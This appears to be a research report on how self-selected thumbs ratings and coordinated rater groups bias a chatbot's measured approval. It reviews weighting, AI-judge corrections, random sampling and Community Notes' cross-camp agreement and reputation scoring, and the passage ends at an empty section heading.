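A small group of committed users can shift a chatbot's approval rate by nearly 20 percentage points even if the chatbot doesn't change. Weighting can remove this error if the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, and if satisfied and dissatisfied people within a group are equally likely to respond. If one is more likely to respond than the other, weighting can make the error larger. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings is usually safer, though many of them won't answer. The evidence comes from arithmetic, surveys on other subjects and simulated chatbot feedback. Nobody seems to have corrected a public chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then checked the result against what all its users thought.

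### A chatbot with two camps

Suppose every user of a chatbot receives the same number of answers. The table covers 100,000 of those answers. A user "approves" of an answer if they would click thumbs-up when asked to rate it.

| Group | Share of users | Answers they approve of | Answers they rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 10% | 95% | 6% | 570 | 30 |
| Skeptics | 5% | 40% | 6% | 120 | 180 |
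| Everyone else | 85% | 80% | 0.5% | 340 | 85 |
| All users | 100% | 79.5% | 1.3% | 1,030 | 295 |

The thumbs ratings show 78% approval, close to the true 79.5%, but only because the two camps' ratings nearly cancel out. Together, the camps make up 15% of users and supply 68% of the ratings.

Now suppose the company signs an unpopular contract, and skeptics start rating 30% of the answers they receive. Neither the model nor their opinion of its answers has changed, but they send 1,500 ratings instead of 300, 900 of them thumbs-down. The overall share of thumbs-up ratings is now 60%. If enthusiasts had increased their ratings to 30% instead, the share for the same model would be 89%.

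Thumbs ratings can also understate a real decline. Suppose nobody protests, but the model gets worse and approval among everyone else falls from 80% to 70%. True approval drops by 8.5 points, to 71%, but approval in the thumbs ratings drops by only about 3 points because the people affected rarely click. In the ratings, a protest by 5% of users would therefore look more than five times as large as a real fault affecting 85% of them.

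### Meng's formula

The size of the error follows a general rule. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between the average of the recorded answers and the true average is always

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between people's opinions and whether they respond, *f* is the share of answers that get a rating, and *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people disagree. For a yes-or-no rating with true approval *p*, *σ* equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.4 when 80% of users approve.

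Suppose users rate 1% of answers and the correlation is −0.05. The error is 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.4, or 20 points, so 60% of the ratings are thumbs-up when users actually like 80% of the answers. With so few answers rated, this correlation means that users rate 2% of the answers they dislike and 0.75% of the answers they like. That is quite a large difference in behaviour, even though a correlation of this size would be negligible in most research.

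Meng also worked out how many randomly chosen ratings would typically be as far off. For a large population, the number is about

*f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²)

With the figures above, this comes to four. The formula uses the share of answers that users rate, not the number of ratings, so a million ratings collected this way are worth about four random ones.

In the two-camp example, the correlation before the protest is about −0.005, and the ratings can never be more informative than about 520 random ones, however many the developer collects. During the protest, the correlation strengthens to −0.08. The developer receives nearly twice as many ratings, but together they are only as informative as about four random ones.

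Meng estimated the same correlation, −0.005, for Donald Trump's supporters in 2016 by comparing a large online survey with the election results. They were slightly less likely than other people to report how they planned to vote. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had reported their plans with that much bias, their answers would have measured his support about as accurately as a random sample of 400. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would have reported a margin of error below 0.1 points, when a realistic one was about 5 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because analysts become more confident in a biased estimate as the dataset grows.

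The formula is exact but easy to misread, because a higher *f* does not always mean a smaller error. If every group in the example rated twice as often, the correlation would rise enough to offset the higher *f*, and the thumbs would show the same percentage as before. More ratings help only if they come disproportionately from people the developer wasn't hearing from.

The formula also assumes that the recorded answers can be trusted, so it measures selection bias but not judgement bias or strategic reporting. A developer can't calculate *ρ* from the ratings, since that would require the opinions of people who didn't respond. Meng could calculate it only because an election later provided the actual result.

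### What happened to large vaccine surveys

Vaccination offered another rare chance to compare large surveys with the truth. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of how many American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
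|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4 points |

In April, the 250,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey were worth fewer than ten random ones. The official counts also had errors, mostly from late reports, but the researchers reached the same conclusion after allowing for errors of up to 10%.

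All three surveys had weighted their results. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education or race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Those omissions can't fully explain the error, because the Census survey adjusted for both and still missed by 14 points. Neither survey asked about party loyalty, which other research had linked both to vaccination and to answering surveys. A developer who weights thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by age and country but doesn't know what raters think of AI could make the same mistake.

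Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender. With those weights, the survey overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the Ipsos survey's advantage therefore came from how Ipsos found participants. It recruited them by mail from a random sample of addresses and lent tablets and internet access to people who had none.

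A developer who accepts a biased approval rate and uses it only to track changes could still be misled, because bias can distort trends too. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, argues that Meng's correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends, and that it leaves out errors other than sampling bias. But both large surveys in the study exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues explain that this can happen even if everyone's willingness to respond stays the same. In January, few people had been vaccinated, so there was little difference for the surveys to exaggerate. By May, the people who liked answering surveys were also much more likely to have had a dose. Thumbs ratings could mislead developers in the same way when a new model pleases one partisan group and annoys another.

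Smaller surveys can also have large errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India. The larger one, with about 25,000 responses a week, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, and the smaller one, with about 2,700, overestimated it by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports that 29 of 34 surveys differed from the official vaccination rate by more than chance would explain. The typical error was about 10 points.

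### Weighting by camp

If the developer knows which camp each rater belongs to, there are two standard ways to correct the thumbs. *Post-stratification* means calculating approval within each group, then weighting each group by its true share of users:

(10% × 95%) + (5% × 40%) + (85% × 80%) = 79.5%

This gives the right answer before and during the protest. The skeptics send five times as many ratings, but 40% of those ratings are still thumbs-up, and skeptics still count as 5% of users.

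*Inverse-probability weighting* works on individual ratings. Each one counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being given, so a rating from someone who rates 0.5% of answers counts as 200, and a rating from someone who rates 6% counts as about 17. The corrected approval rate is

(sum of the weights of all thumbs-up) / (sum of the weights of all ratings)

Before the protest, enthusiasts give 9,500 thumbs-up, skeptics give 2,000 and everyone else gives 68,000. The total is 79,500 out of 100,000, or 79.5% again.

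The two methods agree here because the chance of responding depends only on the group. Inverse-probability weighting is more flexible, since it can also let that chance depend on factors such as the topic or length of the conversation. But it needs current response rates. If the developer kept using the skeptics' old rate of 6% during the protest, each of their ratings would count five times as much as it should, and the corrected figure would be 73%. Post-stratification would avoid this mistake because it uses the groups' shares of users, not their response rates.

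Weighting also makes the result less precise. Before the protest, the developer has 1,325 ratings, but only 425 of them represent 85% of users. The margin of error is about 3.2 points, compared with about 2.2 for a random sample of the same size. The 1,200 extra ratings that skeptics send during the protest barely reduce this margin, because the developer already had enough ratings from them.

The problem gets worse when some people almost never respond. If a group rates one answer in 10,000, weighting counts a single accidental click as 10,000 answers. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that inverse-probability weighting becomes unstable when the chances of a response are small. Meng adds that a small error in estimating a small chance can give one response a huge weight. Most chatbots receive feedback rarely enough for this to matter in practice.

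The bigger practical difficulty is finding out who belongs to which camp. The developer would have to ask raters what they think of AI and the company, and ask a representative sample of users the same questions to learn how large each camp is. It would have to update these answers regularly, because attitudes to AI change noticeably within a few months. Information the company already has, such as country or subscription type, is a substitute only if it's closely related to attitude. If skeptics were spread evenly across countries, weighting by country would leave the protest figure at 60%.

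### When unhappy users click more often

So far, people in the same camp have been equally likely to rate answers they like and answers they dislike. Suppose instead that everyone else is three times as likely to rate an answer they dislike as one they like. They still approve of 80% of answers and rate 0.5% of all answers. But only 57% of their ratings are now thumbs-up, because the answers they dislike get three ratings for every four on the answers they like.

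| Situation | True approval | Thumbs | Thumbs weighted by camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 79.5% | 78% | 79.5% |
| Skeptics protest | 79.5% | 60% | 79.5% |
| Unhappy people among everyone else respond three times as often | 79.5% | 70% | 60% |

In the last case, weighting increases the error from 9 points to 19. The method correctly gives 85% of the weight to the largest group, but that group's ratings are now the misleading ones. Before weighting, the enthusiasts' extra thumbs-up had offset part of this error.

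The developer can't detect this by looking at the ratings more closely. Everyone else received 85,000 answers and sent about 243 thumbs-up and 182 thumbs-down. Each row of this table would produce exactly those numbers:

| True approval among everyone else | Liked answers they rate | Disliked answers they rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.36% | 1.07% | 3 |
| 90% | 0.32% | 2.14% | 6.75 |

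The developer cannot work out true approval from the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks alone, because the response rates of users who approve and users who disapprove are also unknown. Two counts cannot determine three unknowns without outside information. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would reduce random error but would not resolve this ambiguity.

If the developer did know the ratio in the last column, the correction would be simple:

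true odds of approval = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × ratio

For the middle row, 243/182 × 3 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The developer could also run a *sensitivity analysis*, trying several plausible ratios to see how much the answer changes.

Estimates of true approval vary widely with the relative click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Sharma and colleagues report that 76% of the rated Claude conversations in their October 2024 data had a thumbs-up. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, true approval would be 76%. If dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to click, it would be 89%. If satisfied users were three times as likely to click, it would be about 51%. Anthropic's figures don't show which of these is closest.

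### Assuming the missing response rates

In the simulation study mentioned at the start of this report, Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tried to solve this problem by making assumptions about how people use feedback buttons. They took 20,000 AI answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection scored by GPT-4, and counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored at least 7 out of 10. They grouped the answers by topic and dropped about half because they didn't fit any topic well. About 62.5% of the remaining 10,232 answers, which covered 18 topics, were satisfactory.

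They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers. Response rates varied between topics, and in most tests the simulated users were more likely to rate a bad answer than a good one. The table gives the error in the estimated approval rate, in percentage points.

| Highest ratio of response rates, bad answers to good | Raw thumbs | Weighted by topic | Corrected with assumed response rates |
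|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 36 | 25 | 8 |
| 30 | 43 | 31 | 13 |

The paper's abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points, but its results show that the lower figure should be 2.5.

Weighting by topic worked almost perfectly when topics were the only source of bias, but it removed only about a third of the error once dissatisfied users responded more often. The researchers' preferred method did much better because it started from two rough assumptions, that people rate about 7% of good answers and that they are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. It treats both numbers as uncertain and adjusts them to fit the data. Four similar models without these assumptions missed the truth by 22 to 33 points in the test with a maximum ratio of 10.

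The same assumptions increased the error when they were wrong. When response rates didn't differ, the preferred method was off by 12.5 points, five times the error in the raw thumbs ratings. A developer who isn't sure that unhappy users click more often could therefore lose accuracy by correcting for it.

In 50 repetitions with a maximum ratio of 10, the method's 95% range always included the true approval rate, but the range was typically about 40 points wide. In the main test, which had the same maximum ratio, it was slightly narrower, running from 38% to 72%. From that range, a developer could tell that the 26% approval rate in the raw thumbs was far too low, but not whether a new model was a few points better than the old one.

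The test conditions were also fairly favorable to the method. The simulated response rate for good answers averaged 7%, as the researchers had assumed, and the typical ratio was close to their assumed 2.5 unless the maximum was 1 or 30. The simulated users rated about 17% of answers in the main test, but programmers rated 0.6% in the logs that Nam and colleagues studied, so a real developer would have much less data for each topic.

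Morandi and Viswanathan think developers can find suitable assumptions from their own totals. Their shortcut assumes that true approval is about 50%, so the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up equals the ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to satisfied users' response rate. They argue that this isn't circular because the result stays within a reasonable range if true approval is anywhere from 30% to 70%. But a successful chatbot could easily satisfy 90% of its users. At that level of approval, a product with two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up would have a response-rate ratio of 18, not 2. For the Claude data, the shortcut would imply that satisfied users respond about three times as often as dissatisfied ones, the reverse of what the researchers assume.

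In the one real product cited, the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed 34% approval, while the true figure was supposedly 83%. According to an earlier document by Morandi and a colleague, the 83% figure was itself "recovered" from biased feedback, so it isn't evidence that the correction was right.

For partisan feedback, the main limitation is that the method groups conversations by topic, not by what users think of AI. In the two-camp example, if skeptics were spread evenly across topics, a developer who assumed a fixed ratio of 2.5 would estimate approval at 90% before the protest and 79% during it. The second figure happens to be right, but the developer would see an 11-point decline that never happened. Morandi and Viswanathan say their model assumes honest feedback and doesn't handle coordinated campaigns.

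### Using an AI judge to fill the gap

The conversations themselves are another source of outside information, because a developer can have an AI judge read them whether or not the user left a rating. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses these AI judgements as a *shadow variable*. In the standard version, a shadow variable is related to a person's satisfaction but, among equally satisfied people, unrelated to whether they respond.

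For example, suppose an AI judge reads the conversations of everyone in the largest group. Among people who left ratings, it labels 90% of the satisfied ones and 30% of the dissatisfied ones as "happy". Across all conversations, it labels 78% as happy. If true approval is *q*, then

0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.78

so *q* is 80%. The developer has recovered the right answer without knowing either response rate, and despite the judge's many mistakes.

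The correction assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes about silent users as about raters. But people who click thumbs-down may also complain more openly in the conversation, which would make their unhappiness easier for the judge to recognize. If the judge wrongly labeled half of all dissatisfied users as happy, instead of the 30% it mislabels among raters, it would label 82% of conversations happy, and the developer would estimate approval at 87%. The paper tested its method on 3,300 customer-service conversations that people had rated for satisfaction. However, AI models playing the customers decided who would respond, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work when real users stay silent.

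*Doubly robust* methods combine predictions with weighting. The developer starts with the AI judge's average score for all answers, then adds a correction based on how far off the judge was on the answers people rated, with each rating weighted according to its chance of being given. The result is accurate in the long run if either the predictions or the chances are right. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* applies this to human raters who don't resemble the intended users, and has the AI imitate various kinds of people to improve its predictions. Combining the two parts won't help if both fail to account for the same thing, such as the protest.

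*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) warns that when responses within a group resemble one another, the estimate can become precise much more slowly than the number of responses suggests. For example, a developer who treats a hundred ratings from one devoted user as a hundred separate opinions will be too confident in the estimate.

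### Asking a random sample of users

The most direct remedy is to ask users for ratings in randomly chosen conversations. The developer then controls which users are asked, but users still decide whether to answer.

In the two-camp example, suppose the developer asks 10,000 randomly chosen users for a rating, and half of the enthusiasts, 60% of the skeptics and 20% of everyone else answer. Approval is 78%, about the same as the thumbs rating before the protest. If the skeptics then protest, only the 500 who were asked can answer. If all of them do, approval falls to 75%, compared with 60% when anyone could use the thumbs button. Random requests therefore limit how much a determined group can change the result, even without weighting, but the developer has to keep these ratings separate from the ones people volunteer.

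A higher response rate also makes large errors less plausible. If true approval is 80% and the response rate is 1%, an error of 20 points requires people to rate 2% of the answers they dislike and 0.75% of those they like. At a 50% response rate, the same error would require them to rate every answer they dislike and only 37.5% of those they like. Bradley and colleagues give a similar explanation for the accuracy of the Axios-Ipsos survey, in which about half of those invited responded.

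Non-response can still distort the result in less extreme cases. If dissatisfied people among everyone else were 1.5 times as likely to answer the request, the result would be 73%. If a developer assumes nothing about the people who don't respond, then with a 25% response rate and 78% of respondents approving, true approval could be anywhere from 20% to 95%.

Response rates vary widely. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 pieces of feedback from 111 conversations (86.5%) with an AI tool for analysing genetic data. Those users had been recruited for a trial and asked to give feedback, so ordinary chatbot users would surely respond less. *Barriers to vaccine acceptance in the adult population of mainland Finland, 2021* reports that only 20.6% of the 10,105 people invited to take a survey answered it. Young people, people with less education and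 those outside cities were underrepresented, even though the survey had a list of people to contact.

Asking for feedback also burdens users. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) compares automatic requests with feedback buttons that users can ignore. Buttons bring in less feedback, mostly from people who have noticed something good or bad. Automatic requests bring in more, but they interrupt people's work, and some users may give a bad rating because they are annoyed at being asked, which would introduce a new bias. A single question at the end of a task is less likely to cause this bias than a long form in the middle of one.

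The developer of a large chatbot could collect enough ratings without interrupting many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change from 80% approval, a developer needs about 6,300 ratings of each version, or about 50,000 requests for two versions if a quarter of people respond. A chatbot with a million conversations a day could spread those requests over a week and interrupt fewer than 1% of conversations. A smaller product would struggle to collect that many ratings. The 372 programmers in Nam and colleagues' sample had about 6,300 conversations in nine weeks, so asking for a rating after every conversation would produce only about 1,600 ratings at the same response rate. That is enough to measure approval to within about 2 points, but not to reliably detect a 2-point change.

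A developer can also use randomness to study non-response. It can randomly vary the request, showing some users a small button, others a pop-up question, and others an offer of free credit. Because these groups receive equally good answers on average, if approval is 70% with the button and 78% with the offer, the request itself has changed who responds or how they rate. The developer can also follow up with a random selection of the people who ignored the first request. If 20% of users answered at first and 70% of them approved, while a well-paid follow-up finds 84% approval among the other 80%, the best estimate of overall approval is 81%. Some people will ignore the follow-up too, but the developer will have evidence about those who didn't respond at first.

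An AI judge can reduce the number of people the developer needs to ask. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a design where AI scores every item, people review only some of them, and a doubly robust method combines the two sets of scores. Suppose the judge approves of 85% of all answers, but on a random sample of them, people's approval rate is 5 percentage points lower than the judge's. The combined estimate is 80%. If the judge and the people disagree on one answer in ten, about 600 human ratings would be as precise as 1,000 without the judge. Random selection makes this estimate much more trustworthy than the same calculation on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users volunteer, because the developer knows each answer's chance of selection.

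Even random requests don't remove judgement bias or reach people who don't use the product.

### Correcting the data used for training

Correcting the average rating is not enough when a model is trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because training compares particular answers. Researchers have begun to adapt the same methods to training. People mostly rate answers they feel strongly about, so *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, estimates the chance that a user would rate each answer and weights the training data in inverse proportion to it. In the two-camp example, a rating from anyone else would count 12 times as much as one from an enthusiast. The method also allows for mistaken clicks.

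Wang and colleagues report large gains after training with the corrected reward, including 49% on WildGuardMix and 33% on HarmBench, two collections used to test safety, which suggests that correcting the data can make a practical difference. But the weights are right only if the estimated chances are. If people click more often on answers they dislike, and nothing else in the data reveals that dislike, the developer again has three unknown numbers and only two known ones.

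*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats ratings that are missing not at random as an unsolved problem in training and recommends methods that show how far the conclusions depend on untested assumptions. For instance, a developer could train several reward models, each assuming a different ratio between the response rates for bad and good answers. If they all score the same answer highest, the ratio doesn't matter much. If their scores favor different answers, the developer would know to show those answers to a random sample of people.

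In Meta's system for training on hearts, missing feedback can mislead a model in a simpler way. Han and colleagues labelled answers with a heart as 1 and all others as 0. That is reasonable for predicting hearts, but it treats a satisfied user who didn't press the heart the same as a disappointed one. Answers on subjects where people rarely press hearts will get low scores even if they're excellent. The researchers increased the share of hearted answers in the training data from about 0.1% to 10%, which gave the predictor more examples to learn from but didn't correct for who presses hearts or when. They also filtered out unsafe examples to stop the predictor from penalizing justified refusals, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

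Even with perfect data, a developer has to decide what to do when groups want different things. Standard training tends to favour whatever the majority of raters prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives each set of preferences influence in proportion to how many raters hold it, and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting what it wants. The method estimates the size of each group from the comparisons themselves, so the developer doesn't need to ask raters which group they belong to. However, a group's share of raters can differ from its share of users. During the protest, skeptics are 5% of users but send 59% of the ratings, so training in proportion to those ratings would give them about 12 times the influence that their share of users warrants.

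## Can agreement across camps or a reporter's track record correct the bias?

Both methods can limit how much a committed group distorts the totals, but each also filters out some accurate reports. On Community Notes, X's crowd fact-checking scheme, only about one note in nine gets enough agreement between opposing camps to be shown publicly. Reputation scores give more influence to people whose past reports held up, but people may learn to side with the majority to raise their scores. The best evidence on both methods comes from Community Notes, while most work on AI feedback is still proposals and theory.

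### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Twitter at first published a note if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful, a rule that a large enough partisan group could exploit. In early 2022, it switched to an algorithm described by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*. It predicts each rating as

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

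A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The rater intercept is high for generous raters and low for harsh ones. The two factors place raters and notes on a line between two opposing viewpoints. The algorithm has no data on anyone's politics; it places two raters close together if they have rated the same notes alike. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, so the algorithm predicts a higher rating.

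The note intercept measures the popularity that viewpoint and generosity can't explain. In the 2022 version, a note appeared in public if its intercept was at least 0.40, counted as unhelpful if it was −0.08 or below, and needed more ratings if it was in between.

Suppose 100 raters judge chatbot answers. Camp A supplies 80 of them and has a factor of +1, and camp B supplies the other 20 and has a factor of −1. The overall mean is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous.

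| Answer | Camp A approves | Camp B approves | Overall approval | Intercept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by camp A only | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Moderately liked by both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |

For the first answer, 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.40 gives camp A's 95%, and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.40 gives camp B's 15%. A simple vote would favour this answer, but only the second answer passes the 0.40 threshold. The intercept depends on the midpoint between the camps, so camp B's 20 raters count as much as camp A's 80. (The positions that a real algorithm estimates needn't be symmetrical, so the camps won't have exactly equal weight.)

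Now suppose only camp A has rated the first answer. The intercept and factor must add up to 0.75, but the ratings don't determine how much belongs to each. The algorithm chooses the split by penalizing large numbers, and it penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so the intercept is only 0.125 and the factor is 0.625. Even a million more ratings from camp A would not get the answer past the threshold.

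Unlike weighting by group, this doesn't require the developer to ask raters which camp they belong to or to know how large each camp is.

### How well it has worked

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by showing Twitter users misleading tweets with or without notes. In December 2021, notes that the algorithm chose made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen under the old rule. Democrats found the algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

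The researchers had used the same survey to choose this algorithm from several candidates, which tends to overstate how well the chosen one performs. A second survey, in April 2022, found a 26% reduction. It included only notes that the new algorithm had scored highly, so the evidence that the algorithm beats the old rule comes mainly from the first survey.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups afterwards, with the score for this split falling from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Ten outside evaluators rated the later notes more helpful, but they judged only 160 notes, and the difference could be due to chance.

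Other parts of the scheme were also changing, but polarization also declined among people who had contributed in both periods. So the evidence that the new rule made rating less partisan is stronger than the evidence that it produced better notes.

### Most notes never appear

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analyzed 213 million ratings from a June 2026 copy of the Community Notes data. X had published 10.85% of the 2.3 million notes with enough ratings to score.

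| Topic of note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

The 89% of notes that went unpublished isn't an error rate, since many of them were presumably wrong or unnecessary. But the rule also holds back accurate notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the scheme works across languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that raters never reached agreement on 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that notes about four recent elections in the US, UK, France and Germany were at a systematic disadvantage. If one side refuses to accept a true correction,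 the algorithm can't distinguish that correction from a partisan attack.

Agreement rules also give each camp something close to a veto. In the example above, suppose five of camp B's 20 raters decide to mark down the answer that both camps like. Overall approval falls only from 70% to 65%, but camp B's approval falls from 70% to 45%. The intercept drops to 0.375, and the answer no longer passes.

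People have organized to change ratings on Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the loss. Reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

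The rule is also slow. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by the time a post reaches its half-life. Delay matters less to a developer comparing two models than to a platform trying to correct a viral post.

### Applying the rule to chatbot feedback

A developer can't run this algorithm directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The 2022 version required at least five ratings per note and ten per rater, but a chatbot usually writes each answer for one person. Most answers therefore have one rating or none, so the algorithm can't determine which raters agree with each other.

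One solution is to show the same answers to many people, as Stray and colleagues did in their study of political answers. X does something similar with AI-written notes in a program that began in late 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 27 AI accounts enrolled, and human raters judge their notes under the usual rule. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* used such ratings to compare AI-written notes with human ones across political camps. Cross-camp agreement can therefore already measure the quality of AI writing, at least for short factual corrections.

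Using agreement across camps for training is more speculative. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes "reinforcement learning from community feedback", in which a reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a new note. The Community Notes formula would turn those predictions into a note intercept, which would be the reward for an AI that writes notes. The paper presents this as a research agenda, not a tested system.

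*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) offers some evidence on whether a model can predict people's ratings, using data from 42 people who wrote down their opinions on abortion and then rated five statements each. A language model predicted the ratings better when it saw more of a person's opinion. That is encouraging, but 210 ratings on one subject is a small sample, and people who click thumbs-down don't also write out their views.

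Even if the predictions are good, a model trained on them might learn to avoid offending either camp by saying very little. A developer would need to check that answers stayed accurate and specific as their cross-camp scores rose.

The algorithm also might not find the division between enthusiasts and skeptics. When it places raters along a single line of viewpoints, it finds whichever division best explains their ratings. On a chatbot, that might be between people who like long answers and people who like short ones.

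Community Notes already has a version of this problem. When Andreou and Sirivianos gave the algorithm two lines instead of one, it predicted unseen ratings 6% more accurately, while a third line added almost nothing. They interpret the first line as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most disagreement on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, an algorithm with one line can't record that people with similar trust in institutions supported them across the political spectrum.

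Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) warn in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that extra lines may mostly fit noise, because a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes. Andreou and Sirivianos's test on unseen ratings largely resolves this concern for Community Notes, but not for a chatbot, where ratings are much sparser.

### Scoring the people who report

A developer could give more weight to feedback from people with a good track record instead of looking for agreement on each answer. In August 2018, the Washington Post reported that Facebook was giving users who flagged news stories a trust score between 0 and 1. Tessa Lyons, the Facebook manager responsible for fighting misinformation, said people often flagged stories as false because they disagreed with them or wanted to hurt the publisher. If fact-checkers confirmed that a flagged story was false, Facebook gave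 the user's later flags more weight. The company denied having a single, centralized reputation score for each user.

Community Notes instead filters raters by how well they agree with other raters. In the 2022 version, the algorithm first gave every note a provisional label, then dropped anyone whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of those labels. Together with a similar check on note writers, this removed about half of all raters.

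In September 2022, the scheme introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a person's ratings match the final outcome and falls when they don't. New members need a high enough score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that raters in the smaller camp then moved toward the larger one. Their average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41, and their share of all raters fell from 42% to 36%. They also shifted away from controversial notes by about 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

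Alimohammadi and colleagues see this as strategic conformity, but Bertani and colleagues counted it as an improvement when they found people moving toward the centre after the earlier change. Neither study can show whether raters had become fairer or were only guessing what the majority would decide. Looking at notes that experts had checked independently could help answer this. If raters in the smaller camp had become fairer, they should have become more accurate. If they were conforming, they should have joined the majority more often even when it was wrong.

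Alimohammadi and colleagues propose rewarding consistency instead of agreement. The method predicts each person's ratings from their viewpoint and how generously they rate, then gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to the predictions, so a consistent dissenter would keep their influence. It reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, but the average error by only 6%.

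Goyal and colleagues tested a similar weighting and found that it gave the most influence to extreme partisans. Someone who always supports their own side is very easy to predict, as is someone who clicks "not helpful" every time. This is a serious problem for any developer who hopes to reduce partisan bias by giving more weight to consistent users.

Their alternative gives more weight to people whose ratings track a note's estimated quality after the algorithm adjusts for viewpoint. On heavily rated notes from the months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. It also reduced attackers' effect on a note's score in simulated attacks. But the algorithm estimates quality from everyone's ratings, so a person who notices real problems that others miss would still lose influence.

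AI developers can often avoid this circularity by scoring people on whether engineers confirm their reports, much as Facebook relied on fact-checkers. But they should be careful not to count every unconfirmed report as false, which would have penalized the users who were right about Claude's faults in 2025. Community Notes avoids this mistake because it leaves notes that are still waiting for more ratings out of a rater's record.

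The EU's Digital Services Act also sets a high bar for penalties. Online platforms must suspend processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. They must consider the share of a person's notices that were unfounded as well as the number, so well-founded notices count in that person's favor.

The same law lets national regulators appoint *trusted flaggers*, organizations that are independent of the platforms, have expertise in a type of illegal content, and report accurately. Platforms must give their notices priority but don't have to accept them, and an organization can lose the status if its notices are often inaccurate. These rules don't cover chatbot mistakes, but an AI developer could copy the idea, for example by giving a patients' association a fast route for reports about medical advice. Such a group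 could get attention for a problem that would never win a majority vote among users.

### Making dishonest ratings pointless

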